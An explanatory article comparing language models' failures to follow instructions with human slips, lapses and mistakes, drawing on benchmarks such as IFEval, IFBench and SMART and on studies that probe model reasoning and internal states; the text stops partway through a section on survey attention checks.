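# Instruction-following failures in language models compared with human error

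## Kinds of error and how compliance is measured

A language model is a computer program that continues a text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models, and much of what people type into them is instructions, such as to translate a letter, keep it to one paragraph or leave out the names. The models sometimes break clear instructions that are well within their ability. For example, a model asked for 100 words may write 130, or it may use a word the user has forbidden. People make similar errors, which psychologists have collected and sorted for more than a century. Standard tests of how exactly language models follow instructions date from about 2023.

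Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model receives the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, any document the user has pasted in, and the conversation so far as one long sequence of tokens. Markers separate the parts, but there is no separate input for instructions. From that sequence the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the end, and repeats the cycle until the answer is complete. A comma therefore remains possible even after an instruction to avoid commas. The instruction is a few tokens near the start of the text, and it has to keep commas improbable at every step, including steps hundreds of tokens later.

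A language model trained only to predict text may well continue a question with three more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. To make it follow instructions, developers train it further on many requests paired with good answers. They then use reinforcement learning, in which a human rater, another model or a short program scores the model's answers, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more probable. This gives the model a strong tendency to follow instructions but does not guarantee that it will.

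A user might paste a news article under the request "Summarise this in 100 words, use no commas, end with the words Over to you". The task is to summarise the article. The word count, the ban on commas and the closing phrase are constraints, which are requirements on the answer beyond the task. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (Purpura, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes task accuracy, which is whether the core output is right, from compliance, which is whether it follows the rules about form. An excellent summary would therefore fail on compliance if it ran to 140 words, and a meaningless text would pass if it met all three constraints.

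### Slips, lapses, mistakes and violations

The best-known classification of human error comes from the psychologists Donald Norman and James Reason and is based on what the person meant to do. In *Categorization of Action Slips*, Norman (1981) defined a slip as an action that the person did not intend, and used roughly 1,000 recorded incidents to identify where errors arise between intention and movement. In *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, Reason sorts errors by whether the person meant to act and, if so, whether the action went as planned. If the action did not go as planned, the error is a slip or a lapse. If it went as planned but missed its goal, the plan was at fault, and the error is a mistake.

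Reason uses hospital examples to illustrate the types of error. A doctor who writes 5 milligrams instead of 0.5 has made a slip. A nurse who gives a dose late has had a lapse, which is a failure of memory. A doctor who uses the wrong formula to adjust an antibiotic for a patient with kidney trouble has made a rule-based mistake, since the doctor had stock rules and applied the wrong one. A junior doctor who doesn't know that kidney disease calls for an adjustment, and so makes none, has made a knowledge-based mistake because he or she had no rule to apply.

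Violations are different because the person breaks the rule on purpose. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, says they are usually well meant, because the worker is trying to get the job done and the procedure makes that harder. It also warns that investigators often mistake a badly trained worker's error for a violation, and that some errors do not fit a single category.

### Comprehension, reasoning and execution

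It is hard to say what a language model intended to do, and it may not have intended anything, so researchers tend to classify its failures by the stage at which it went wrong. In a comprehension failure, the model misunderstands the instruction. In a reasoning failure, it understands the instruction but works out the wrong way to follow it. In an execution failure, it understands the instruction and works out how to follow it, but its answer does not comply or stops complying halfway through.

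Several papers use versions of this split. *Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Across Languages* (2025) distinguishes misunderstanding the problem, such as computing an area when the question asked for a perimeter, from conceptual errors, such as using the formula for a circle's area to find its circumference, and from errors in carrying out a correct step, such as setting x = 3 × 7 and getting 22. *LogicIF* (2025) tests whether models can follow the steps of a program described in ordinary language without running any code. Its error classes separate misreading the description, running the loops and branches wrongly, and losing track of a variable's value. All three were among the most common errors.

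The nearest match is *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026), on prompts whose instructions conflict and where some outrank others. It concerns reasoning models, which write out a long working before the answer, and it classifies each failure by comparing the working with the answer:

- an identification failure, where the working omits or misstates an instruction that ought to apply;
- a conflict resolution failure, where the working contains the right instructions but settles wrongly which of them govern the answer;
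- a response realization failure, where the working reaches the right decision and the answer departs from it anyway.

The paper classifies identification failures as reasoning errors, although misstating an instruction looks like a failure to understand it. Omission is harder to classify, because the model may have misread the instruction, or the instruction may have stopped affecting its output by then.

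Here is how the two classifications line up, with the example request supplying the cases. The "writer" can be a person or a model.

| Stage of failure | Human category | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | Mistake, sometimes a slip | The writer takes "100 words" as a minimum and produces 160 |
| Reasoning | Mistake | The writer knows the limit and plans five sentences of 25 words |
| Execution: wrong action | Slip | A comma gets in after "However" |
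| Execution: missing step | Lapse | The summary stops without "Over to you" |
| None of the three | Violation | The writer keeps the commas in a list of names because the list is unreadable without them |

Comprehension failures, in the top row, fit least well. A writer who sees "100 words" correctly but treats it as a minimum has made a mistake, because the plan was wrong from the start. But Reason puts misperceived signals among the slips and lapses, as when a train driver who has always met a green light at a certain point sees a red one as green. Norman likewise lists misjudging the situation as a source of slips. Someone who glances at "no commas" and sees "no colons" has made this kind of error, which is also a comprehension failure. Violations fall outside the three stages because the writer understood the instruction, knew what to do and could have done it.

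### One faulty answer, several causes

Suppose the summary has 97 words and no commas but lacks the closing phrase "Over to you". One writer might have taken the phrase for the requester's own sign-off, which is a comprehension failure. Another might have understood it but wrongly thought that adding it would break the word limit, although the total would be only 100. A third might have meant to add it and forgotten. A fourth might have left it out deliberately because it sounded silly. All four texts would be identical, so the text alone can't show why the phrase is missing.

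Reason argues that an intended step can be lost during planning, storage in memory, execution, or the check that things are going to plan. He therefore expects omissions to be the most frequent human error, and reports that they are. Norman concluded that "Most slips have multiple causes." He once told a conference that a talk said nothing about the "reputation" of information when he meant "representation". The two words sound alike and are the same part of speech, and a Freudian would add that he had doubts about the speaker's reputation.

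For decades, nearly all research on spreadsheet errors has examined finished spreadsheets. Panko (2008), in *Revisiting the Panko-Halverson Taxonomy of Spreadsheet Errors*, distinguishes classifying errors by their visible form from classifying them by a theory of why they happened, and points out that finished work gives evidence only of the form. Finished work also gives a skewed sample of errors, because people catch some types more often than others. Panko describes a 1984 study in which Allwood watched students solve mathematics problems and logged 327 errors. About 60% were errors of execution, but the students caught most of those as they worked, so only 29% of the errors left at the end were of that type. Skipped steps made up 9% of the errors committed but another 29% of those left at the end, because the students noticed none of them.

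### Checking compliance by program

The standard measurements for language models check the finished answer. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) set the pattern with a test called IFEval. It uses only constraints that a short program can check, because human graders are slow and expensive, models used as graders make errors of their own, and an instruction like "write with a funny tone" has no clear standard. The test has 541 prompts, each containing one or more of 25 kinds of constraint, such as a word count, a ban on commas or a fixed closing phrase. The example request could nearly be one of these prompts, but IFEval's word counts are qualified with "at least", "around" or "at most". With a bare "100 words", whoever writes the program must decide whether 96 is acceptable.

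Even these checks need some judgement. If a model closes with "Over to you" in bold type, a program looking for the exact phrase at the end will miss it because of the asterisks that produce the bold. IFEval therefore has a strict score and a loose one. The loose check tries eight versions of the answer, covering every combination of removing the font marks, the first line and the last line, and passes a constraint if any version satisfies it. An answer can then pass even if it adds "Hope this helps!" on a new line after the closing phrase. The loose check also passes some answers that break a constraint, as Zhou and colleagues acknowledge. For example, an overlong summary may meet its word limit once its first line is removed. And because each constraint is tested separately, an answer can pass on length with its last line included and on the closing phrase with that line removed.

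A compliance rate can count individual constraints or whole answers. If the checker treats "100 words" as a maximum, the 97-word summary above meets two of its three constraints. It adds two passes to the per-constraint rate but counts as a failure for joint compliance, the share of answers that satisfy every constraint. On IFEval's strict score in 2023, GPT-4 followed 83.57% of individual constraints but met every constraint in only 76.89% of prompts. PaLM 2 S, a smaller Google model, scored 55.76% and 43.07%. These gaps are modest because IFEval averages about one and a half constraints per prompt.

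The gap between the pass rate for individual constraints and the share of answers that meet every constraint depends on whether failures cluster. If each of three constraints passes 90% of the time, the share of answers that meet all three is 90% when the failures all fall on the same answers, about 73% when they are independent, and 70% when no two fall on the same answer. The same arithmetic applies to human work. Panko (2008), in *Thinking is Bad*, puts people's accuracy at 95 to 98% per spreadsheet formula, which gives a sheet with ten formulas an 18 to 40% chance of containing an error if errors are independent.

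In IFEval, "prompt-level accuracy" means joint compliance, the share of answers that meet every constraint. Purpura and colleagues use nearly the same name for the average share of constraints that each answer meets, which is a more lenient measure because it gives partial credit.

By 2025, many leading models and some very small ones scored above 80% on IFEval. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) argues that the models had overfitted to IFEval's 25 kinds of constraint rather than learning the general skill. The paper introduces IFBench, a test that adds 58 new kinds of constraint (one requires two statements for every question) to 300 prompts from real users. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50% on it. Tülu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters, scored 82.4% on IFEval but 28.9% on IFBench.

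The drop alone does not prove overfitting, because the new constraints are also harder; the researchers picked them partly for difficulty. A training experiment in the same paper is better evidence. It kept the same constraint and changed only the numbers. Models trained on sentence limits between 20 and 40 did consistently worse on limits between 1 and 20 than models trained on that lower range.

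Pyatkin and colleagues also used the checking programs to supply the reward in reinforcement learning, with training constraints that do not appear in IFBench. This took one version of Tülu from 25.5% to 44.6% on IFBench. The same model's score on AlpacaEval, a test of general answer quality, fell from 33.5 to 21.3. The trade-off shows in a request for a tiramisu recipe that uses no word twice: many models write a proper recipe and break the constraint, while models with the extra training tend to keep the constraint at the recipe's expense. (Whether an ordinary model's repeated words there are a slip or something closer to a violation, the checker cannot tell.)

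Scores have risen considerably since. In late November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark* page ranked Grok 4.3 first with 83.3%, followed by Grok 4.20 and MiniMax-M3 with 82.9% each. The firm, which tests models independently, runs 294 of the questions five times and marks the answers by rule. All three models date from June 2026 or earlier.

IFBench scores do not closely track general ability. Ai2 (2026), the institute behind the test, reported in May that recent Gemini models scored 77 to 78% and GPT-5.5 scored 75.9%, while three Claude models scored between 54.3% and 58.6%, although one of them, Claude Opus 4.7, ranked near the top of Artificial Analysis's overall ranking. Declan Jackson of Artificial Analysis attributed the mismatch to laboratories' heavy investment in coding and tool use, which rarely improves exact instruction following as a by-product. Given how much direct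 training improved Tülu's scores, part of the spread may reflect which developers trained on checkable constraints.

Ai2 wrote in its post that IFBench had not saturated. A month later Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped it from the overall ranking "due to saturation", saying that it no longer separated the leading models well enough. That reason is hard to reconcile with a spread of more than 20 points between model families. At a score of 83%, about one answer in six still fails, so saturation here does not mean that models have stopped making errors.

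### Five senses of "the same mistake"

The security writer Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders have claimed that AI mistakes are unlike human ones. Whether that is right depends on what "unlike" means, since the mistakes can be compared in at least five ways. Suppose a group of people and a language model all carry out the example request on the same fifty articles.

1. Same rate. People and model each break at least one constraint in, say, 20% of their summaries.
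2. Same conditions. Whatever raises one rate raises the other: longer articles, perhaps, or a fourth constraint.
3. Same difficult items. The particular articles that trip people up also trip up the model, for instance one so full of lists that commas are hard to avoid.
4. Same wrong answers. On a given article both go wrong identically, with a comma in the same place or "Over to us" at the end.
5. Same cause. The same kind of process produced the error in both.

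People and a model can fail equally often but on entirely different articles. They can also fail on the same article in different ways; one might use a forbidden comma while the other gets the length wrong by writing 120 words. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) found that models' errors fell into the various categories in roughly human proportions, but order effects (changes caused by the order of presentation) were weaker and less consistent in the models than in people.

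It is hardest to establish that two errors have the same cause, partly because the answer depends on how finely one describes a cause. Suppose a person and a model both put a comma after "However" after being told not to. The person typed it out of practice while thinking about something else. The model gave the comma a high probability because its training text nearly always has one there. Both errors come from habit, if "habit" means that a frequent pattern overrode a recent instruction, but a typist's motor routine and a probability computed over tokens have little in common as mechanisms.

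## Telling a misunderstood instruction from a failure to carry it out

Researchers can rarely tell from a wrong answer alone whether an instruction was misunderstood or carried out badly, so they need other evidence. They can question the person or model about one stage of the task at a time, check whether the wrong answers would be right for some other task, ask the person or model to state a rule and then apply it, or read the working. With a model, they can also inspect the numbers it computes on the way to an answer.

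All these methods rely on the distinction between competence and performance, which Noam Chomsky introduced into linguistics in the 1960s. Competence is what speakers know of their language, and performance is what they say, including false starts and slips of the tongue. Someone who says "the keys to the cabinet is missing" usually knows that "keys" takes "are", and will agree at once when corrected. With instructions, competence means understanding the instruction and being able to follow it. A writer who put a comma in a summary that should have none lacked competence if they took "no commas" to mean "no colons". If they understood the instruction and could have followed it, the comma was a failure of performance.

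A correct answer is fairly good evidence of competence, although people and models sometimes reach one by luck or a shortcut. A wrong answer is much weaker evidence of incompetence, because someone who fully understands the task can still get it wrong through tiredness, habit or forgetting an instruction.

### Questioning one stage at a time

When a pupil gets a word problem wrong, the teacher has to work out whether the pupil misunderstood the question or understood it and made a mistake in answering it. In the 1970s the Australian educator Anne Newman devised an interview to find out. The interviewer asks the pupil to read the problem aloud, say what they have to find, explain how to find it, do the working and write down the answer. These requests test five stages in order: reading, comprehension, transformation (turning the words into a calculation), process skills (doing the calculation)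 and encoding (writing the result as an answer to the question). The interviewer attributes the error to the first stage the pupil fails, since a pupil who misreads a problem will usually get the later stages wrong too.

Hou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SMART*, use a problem that shows the stages well. A container ship leaves a pier and travels north. An aircraft carrier leaves 4 hours later at 30 miles per hour and catches up after travelling for 8 hours. What was the container ship's average speed? The carrier covers 240 miles in its 8 hours, and the ship covers the same distance in 12, so the ship's speed is 20 miles per hour. Here is how a pupil could go wrong at each stage:

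| Stage | Error | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | Reads "8 hours" as "6 hours" | 18 mph |
| Comprehension | Takes the 8 hours as the ship's travelling time | 15 mph |
| Transformation | Knows both times but multiplies 30 by 12 and divides by 8 | 45 mph |
| Process skills | Sets up 240 ÷ 12 and gets 24 | 24 mph |
| Encoding | Works out 20 and writes the wrong unit | 20 miles |

Errors in reading or comprehension are comprehension failures, and errors in transformation are reasoning failures. Errors in calculating or writing the answer are usually execution failures, unless the pupil never learned to divide.

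The interview is inherently limited because it takes place after the error and under different conditions. Asking the pupil to explain the question sends them back to the text. A pupil who skipped the word "later" the first time may notice it now and solve the problem without trouble. Newman reasonably classed errors that disappear in this way as careless, but this leaves open whether the original slip was in reading, calculating or writing.

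SMART turns the stages into separate tests for language models. It follows the mathematician George Pólya, who divided problem solving into understanding the problem, devising a plan, carrying it out and looking back. Hou and colleagues took 2,000 existing problems and made four tests from each:

- Understanding. The model fills in a form with the goal, the known and unknown quantities, the relationships between them, and any irrelevant details, such as the ship's heading.
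- Reasoning. The model writes the problem in a formal language, and a separate program solves it. Poor arithmetic can't affect the score.
- Arithmetic. The model gets the bare calculation (a = 30, b = 8, c = 4, d = b + c, e = ab/d) and has to find e. There is no story to misread.
- Reflection and refinement. The model gets a worked solution with a planted error, and has to name the type of error and then correct it.

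Of the 22 models, 21 scored between 93 and 96 on understanding, but reasoning scores ranged from 9% to 94%. Models with similar final-answer accuracy could also differ in reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o4-mini each solved about 94% of the original problems, but Claude scored 74% on the reasoning test and o4-mini 91%. Hou and colleagues conclude that models are generally good at understanding problems and that the bottlenecks come in later steps.

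The scores do not quite support that, because they are on different scales. Two language models graded the understanding forms from 1 to 100 for similarity to a reference form, but the reasoning test was pass or fail. A form that was correct except for whose 8 hours they were might well score 90, yet anyone who worked from it would get the wrong speed. The difference in scales also affects an experiment in which the researchers added irrelevant sentences to the problems. GPT-4.1 lost 7 points on understanding and 27 on reasoning, and the researchers concluded that the sentences mainly harmed reasoning. But a model that mistook one irrelevant sentence for a condition would lose only a few points on the form and still fail the reasoning test.

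The researchers checked whether the formal language was the obstacle in the reasoning test by giving models a correct worked solution to translate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded 96% of the time, and the other four models all scored above 92%. So the difficulty lay mostly in finding the solution.

The arithmetic scores are harder to interpret. Phi-4, a small model with 14 billion parameters, scored 96%, while the much stronger GPT-4.1 scored 46%. The prompt asked for the answer in square brackets, rounded to five decimal places, and a rule-based program checked it. Some of the failures may therefore have been formatting errors that the program counted as arithmetic errors. Formatting errors are unlikely to explain all of the failures, since GPT-4.1's accuracy fell below 10% when the numbers had nine digits.

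Hou and colleagues also argue that the tests measure separate abilities, partly because models' ranks on understanding barely correlated with their ranks on arithmetic (0.06, where 1 would be perfect agreement). But 21 models scored within three points of each other on understanding, so their order depends on fractions of a point, and noise alone would probably produce a correlation near zero.

A deeper problem with SMART, as with Newman's interview, is that passing the understanding test is evidence of competence but can't show that the model used that competence while solving the problem. The tests are new tasks with new prompts. A model evidently doesn't have to pass them to reach an answer, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the right final answer but failed the reasoning test on 23% of the problems. Similarly, a model that lists every condition when asked only to list them can still drop one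 while solving the problem.

One way to test a diagnosis of a model's errors is to target the diagnosed weakness and see whether the model improves. Hou and colleagues prompted four models to recheck their work at the stage where each was weakest. Qwen2.5-72B's final-answer accuracy rose from 41% to 53%. Two others gained about 2 percentage points or less, and the smallest, Llama 3.1 8B, got slightly worse.

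### Scoring answers against the wrong task

Someone who consistently misunderstands an instruction should give wrong answers that would be right for the task they thought they had. A writer who took "100 words" as a minimum would produce summaries of, say, 110, 140 and 160 words, but never one of 90. A researcher can test for a suspected misreading by scoring the answers against it.

Hu and Lewis (2024), in *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?*, used the n-back task, a standard test of working memory, to tell a misunderstood instruction from a failure to carry it out. The participant sees letters one at a time and says whether each matches the letter *n* steps earlier. In the sequence k, m, k, the last letter is a match in 2-back, where it is compared with the first k, but not in 1-back, where it is compared with m.

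Gong and colleagues (2024) had found that GPT-3.5's scores dropped sharply from 1-back to 3-back. They concluded that the model had a working memory limit of about three items, much like people's. Hu and Lewis suspected instead that some models were doing a different task. They had each model name the earlier letter it was comparing against, so that they could see which task each answer fitted. Each test had 50 sequences of 24 letters, and the model saw the instructions and a complete worked example before each sequence.

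All eight models named the right letter essentially every time on 1-back. On 2-back they fell into three groups.

Four of the smaller models, including Qwen 1.5 14B and Llama 3.1 8B, named the right letter only 9 to 15% of the time. Hu and Lewis examined the Qwen model and found that its answers fitted 1-back almost perfectly from beginning to end, although it had been told to do a different task.

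GPT-3.5 was right 51% of the time and Gemma 2 27B was right 57% of the time. Gemma, the one Hu and Lewis examined in detail, usually began with 2-back, but about halfway through the sequence, answers that fitted 1-back became more common than correct ones. On 3-back, it soon drifted to 2-back.

Qwen 2 72B and Llama 3.1 70B mostly kept to the task. Llama named the right letter 99% of the time on 2-back and 93% on 3-back.

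Hu and Lewis then tested comprehension more directly. They wrote three sets of answers, one correct for 1-back, one for 2-back and one for 3-back, and measured the probability each model assigned to them after the 2-back instructions. Llama 70B gave the 2-back answers the highest probability from the instructions alone. Gemma did so only when the prompt also included the worked example. Even with the example, Qwen 14B still gave the 1-back answers the highest probability.

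Gemma's drift could still have been a memory problem, so Hu and Lewis gave the model the correct instructions and example, filled in the first several answers themselves, and let it continue. When the supplied answers followed 1-back, Gemma's own answers increasingly did too, and the effect was stronger when more answers were supplied. Supplying correct answers had much less influence. This suggests that the model drifts because its own mistakes become part of the text it continues, so a few early errors make the same error more likely later.

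This undercuts the memory explanation because planting wrong answers doesn't add any letters to remember. It changes only the task implied by the earlier answers, and that was enough to change Gemma's behaviour. Two other results also weaken the memory explanation. Hu and Lewis gave Qwen 14B practice sequences of just four letters and corrected it after each attempt. It never got two in a row right in ten attempts, which a limited memory can hardly explain. They also tested Llama 70B on 10-back, where it named the right letter 57% of the time. This rose to 72% when they first showed it worked examples of every version from 1-back to 10-back, even though it had the same number of letters to keep track of.

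This does not rule out a memory limit. Llama's accuracy still fell as *n* increased, and Hu and Lewis claim only that misunderstanding and drift explain the poor scores "at least in part". The planting experiment used Gemma, whereas the original claim was about GPT-3.5, and their similar scores don't prove that the two models failed for the same reason.

A more general weakness of the method is that answers that fit the wrong task do not prove that the model misunderstood the right one. Comparing each letter with the one just before it is also the easiest thing to do for someone who has lost track, and a tired person might do it while still knowing the rule. Psychologists call it goal neglect when people can state an instruction but don't act on it. Gemma's early correct answers show that it had worked out the task, at least when given an example. For Qwen 14B, misunderstanding is the simpler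 explanation, but a strong tendency to copy the nearest letter would produce the same answers.

### Asking for the rule, then its application

Another approach is to ask for the rule first. If a model can explain a rule and then breaks it, ignorance of the rule can't be the reason. Zhang (2025), in *Comprehension Without Competence*, argues that language models do this systematically. When Zhang asked Claude Sonnet 4 whether 9.9 was greater than 9.11, it answered that 9.11 was larger. Yet it could explain how to line up the decimal points and compare digit by digit, and it compared the same two numbers correctly when working through them as a teaching example.

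(The terms are confusing here. "Competence" in Zhang's title means being able to do something, and "comprehension" means being able to explain it. In Chomsky's sense, a model that can explain a rule but applies it unreliably may well have the competence and be failing in performance.)

Mancoridis and colleagues (2025) call a related pattern "Potemkin understanding", after the sham villages of Russian legend. They argue that a short exam works for people because people misunderstand a concept in a limited number of ways, and a few well-chosen questions will catch most of them. If a model can define a concept correctly but misapply it in ways no person would, then in their view a good score on the same exam does not show that the model understands the concept.

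One objection is that people's ability to explain a rule can also differ from their ability to follow it. English speakers say "a big red ball" and never "a red big ball", but few could state the rule. A language student can recite a rule of grammar and break it in the next sentence. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle made a similar distinction between knowing that something is the case and knowing how to do something. So a gap between explaining a rule and applying it does not by itself show that the explanation was given without understanding, or that models are unlike people. Zhang would reply that in people, fluent explanation usually goes with the ability to execute. Mancoridis and colleagues could accept that people show the gap too, and argue that the important question is whether models misapply rules in the ways people do. Testing either claim requires giving people and models the same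 rules and scoring both how they explain them and how they apply them.

In Zhang's main example, the model may also have misunderstood the question. In software, version 9.11 comes after version 9.9, and GPT-4o brought up version numbers when it defended the same wrong answer. Zhang found related confusions in an older model, LLaMA2-7B, which continued "9.11 is a" with words such as "day" and "tragedy", and "9.9 is a" with "number" and "decimal". If a model takes 9.11 for a version number or a date, its error is a comprehension failure, whether or not it knows how to compare decimals.

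Zhang goes much further and argues that the design of these models makes reliable execution impossible. Part of the evidence is a map of how LLaMA2-7B represents 250 arithmetic problems. Explanations of a method fell in one region, while equations and word problems with their results fell in another. But explanations also use different words from statements of results, so the map might reflect only differences in wording rather than separate routes for explaining a method and carrying it out. The conclusion also applies only to models that work without tools or written reasoning. In SMART, the reasoning model o4-mini scored 98% on arithmetic and held up well with nine-digit numbers. Zhang regards written reasoning as a workaround for the limitation, but that distinction matters little to someone who wants a correct answer.

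A simpler version of the test for everyday instructions is to ask the model what it was told to do. If a model leaves "Over to you" off the end of a summary but afterwards lists all three constraints correctly, it is less likely that it couldn't understand the instruction about the closing phrase. This isn't conclusive, because the model processes the instruction again to answer the question, this time with a prompt that specifically asks about it. Asking beforehand avoids this problem, but the model's list of constraints then becomes part of the text it continues from, so it also acts as a reminder.

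### Labelling the written working

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, so researchers can look through it for the point where things went wrong, much as a teacher can by watching a student work instead of marking a finished exam.

In *Improving Mathematical Reasoning Capabilities in Large Language Models*, Yoshida, Nishida and Nishida (2026) manually reviewed Llama 3.3 70B's incorrect solutions to 583 competition-style problems and sorted the errors into 21 types. Some solutions contained more than one.

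| Group of errors | Number |
|---|---|
| Logic and reasoning | 230 |
| Understanding the problem | 185 |
| Arithmetic and algebra | 135 |
| Knowledge of mathematical concepts | 32 |
| Other | 52 |

The errors of understanding included 53 cases where the model ignored a condition and 31 where it made one up. In one problem, a friend has at least 200 eggs, and packing them in twelves or in thirteens leaves one over. The model answered 157, which meets every condition except the minimum of 200. The right answer is 313.

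These results seem to conflict with those from SMART, where the same Llama model scored 95 on understanding. Part of the difference is in the material. Yoshida and colleagues looked only at failures, and 69 of their 185 errors of understanding came from misreading figures, tables and graphs. But their method can also detect when the model drops a condition while solving the problem, which SMART's can't.

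In the egg problem, the label "ignored a condition" doesn't show whether the model never took in the 200 or took it in and then lost it. The researchers tried a prompt that told the model to check, among other things, whether it had extracted every condition. The model then mentioned the 200 and got 313. So it could understand the condition, but something about the first attempt kept it from using that condition.

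Some cases are clearer, such as the 37 Yoshida and colleagues counted in which the model worked out the right result and then gave a different one as its final answer. These are execution failures almost by definition, and they resemble the response realization failures described earlier. When the working is wrong, it is much harder to tell why.

Labelling failures by hand is slow, so larger studies use a language model to do it. In *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas*, Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues (2026) gave a model the question, any reference answer, correct answers from other models and the wrong answer, and asked it to find and name the first major error. They applied this to about 7,000 failures by 83 models on 35 sets of questions, including IFEval. The most common types of error were leaving out a required element (16%), misinterpreting what the task required (12%) and faulty logical reasoning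 (9%).

Going by those figures, omissions and misreadings of the request seem at least as common as bad logic, if the labels can be trusted. In one published example, GPT-4o was asked "what does tasmar contain" and replied that Tasmar is a brand name for the drug tolcapone, then explained what it treats. The reference answer also listed the inactive ingredients, including the talc and the dyes, so the labelling model recorded an omission. It could as easily have recorded a misunderstanding, since GPT-4o may have taken the question to be about the active drug. One could also say that the question was vague and GPT-4o's reading was sensible.

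In another example, DeepSeek-V3 had to choose which Soviet policy best matched a speech by Stalin, and it picked the launch of Sputnik instead of the Warsaw Pact. It had considered the Warsaw Pact by name and rejected it, but the labelling model wrongly wrote that DeepSeek "never mentions the Warsaw Pact".

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues checked the labels, mostly with a second language model, which accepted 91% of the individual analyses. It preferred the assigned category to a randomly chosen one 92% of the time, but this was an easy test, since most random categories would be obviously wrong. Two models can also agree because they make the same mistakes.

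The choice of categories strongly affects how consistently errors are labeled. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Error Classification of Large Language Models on Math Word Problems*, asked GPT-4o to sort errors into nine fixed types. It was right 36% of the time and often gave the same error different labels on different tries. When the researchers used categories they had built from the errors themselves, accuracy rose to 83%.

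Sun and colleagues used categories of that kind to label about 305,000 wrong solutions from 15 models. Misunderstanding the problem's requirements accounted for 11.9% of the errors of GPT-3.5-turbo and 4.8% of those of o1-mini, a later reasoning model. o1-mini made 84% fewer of these errors than GPT-3.5-turbo, and roughly 62% fewer errors overall. If the labels are right, comprehension improved more than the other skills the problems required. In the Llama family, such errors were a smaller share of the total for larger models than for small ones.

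Even a perfectly consistent label describes only the written working, which may not be what produced the answer. Zhang cites a survey by Plaat and colleagues (2024) reporting evidence that models sometimes reach a conclusion first and construct the reasoning afterwards, and that written reasoning can improve answers even when some of its steps are invalid. If so, the first error in the text may not be the one that caused the wrong answer.

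The prompt that fixed the egg problem gives a rough test of this. It warned models about eight of the common error types that Yoshida and colleagues had found in Llama's work. If the labels had identified the causes of Llama's errors, one might expect Llama to benefit most. But Llama's wrong answers on 4,300 problems fell by only 3%, from about 1,111 to 1,079, while Qwen3-32B's fell by 36%, even though nobody had labelled its errors. This doesn't show that the labels were wrong, since a model can fail to act on a good warning. But the researchers did not label the errors that remained, so the results don't show whether the warnings reduced the types of error they named or just errors in general.

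### Reading internal states

Researchers can examine a language model's internal activity as well as what it writes. The model represents each token at every layer of its network as a long list of numbers, called activations, and researchers can record all of them. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) compares this with brain scanning, where each point in the image averages the activity of hundreds of thousands of neurons.

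The usual tool is a linear probe. The researcher collects the model's activations on many prompts and labels each prompt by outcome, such as whether the model kept to the word limit. A simple program then looks for a weighted sum of the activations that separates the two groups. If the same sum also separates new prompts, the activations contain information about the outcome.

*LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) describes probes that use only activations from the end of the prompt, before the model starts its answer. If such a probe can predict a failure, a slip partway through the answer can't be the full explanation, because at least some of the cause was already present. That cause could be a misreading of the instruction, or the activations might only reflect how hard the task is. To check whether prompt length could explain the predictions, the study compares its probes with one that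 uses only the number of words in the prompt.

In *Do LLMs "Know" Internally When They Follow Instructions?*, Heo and colleagues found a direction in the activations that predicted whether a model would comply. The direction generalized to new tasks but not to new types of instruction, and it seemed to reflect how the prompt was phrased more than how hard the instruction was. It is therefore a poor candidate for a general signal that a model has understood an instruction.

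*How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) later trained probes to predict which of two conflicting instructions a model would follow, and the best scored 0.97. According to the paper, a high score is expected, because a model that sometimes follows one instruction and sometimes the other must differ internally between the two cases. Surface features of the prompts already predicted the outcome at about 0.80, so the probe added about 17 points. In Llama 3.1 8B, three ways of computing the probe each separated the outcomes cleanly, but at different layers, so a successful probe does not reveal where in the network the model makes the choice.

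If every prompt with a word limit also asks for a summary, a probe meant to detect whether a model has registered the limit may only be detecting summaries. The title of *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) sums up this common worry. One safeguard is to train the probe on arbitrary labels too. If it learns those just as well, its success on the real labels is weak evidence about the model.

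A better safeguard is to vary only the instruction. *Beyond Linear Decodability* (2026) does this with models that control robots. It uses 256 scenes, each containing several objects and paired with several instructions that refer to different objects. Because the image of a scene is identical, pixel for pixel, under every instruction, a probe that identifies the requested object can't be relying on the image alone. The study applies its probes to a model that doesn't follow instructions and to a version of it that does. If a probe can identify the requested object even in the model that doesn't follow instructions, that model has read the instruction and the failure comes at a later stage.

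Even that would not show that the model uses the information, because information can be present in a network without affecting what it does. Researchers also have to change the activations and see whether the behaviour changes. Heo and colleagues did this and found that pushing the activations along the direction they had identified made compliance more common, which is better evidence than prediction alone.

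Internal measurements also don't always mean the same thing in different models. Hu and Lewis looked at attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens. One component of Qwen 2 72B seemed to show the model doing the 2-back task directly, since in one sequence an average of 72% of its attention went to the letter the task required. No component of Llama 3.1 70B gave the right letter more than 9%, even though Llama was better at 2-back.

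| Method | What it can separate | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Questioning by stage | Understanding, planning and calculating | The questions change the task, and ability shown on one may go unused on the other |
| Scoring against the wrong task | A steady misreading from gradual drift | Habit can produce the same answers as a misreading |
| Rule, then application | Not knowing a rule from not applying it | The two are separate skills in people as well |
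| Labelling the working | A wrong plan from a right plan badly carried out | The working may not show what caused the answer |
| Probing internal states | Information the model lacks from information it fails to use | A probe may pick up the format of the prompt, or information that has no effect |

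## Skipping or misreading the request

People often fail to follow an instruction because they never read it. Survey researchers detect this with an instructional manipulation check. *Instructional manipulation checks* (Oppenheimer, Meyvis and Davidenko, 2009) describes a questionnaire item that looks like the questions around it and seems to ask about sports. The instructions tell participants to ignore the list of sports and click on the title instead. Anyone who picks a sport, or just presses the button to continue, fails.

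| Group | Participants | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Students considering a psychology degree | 336 | 17.5% |
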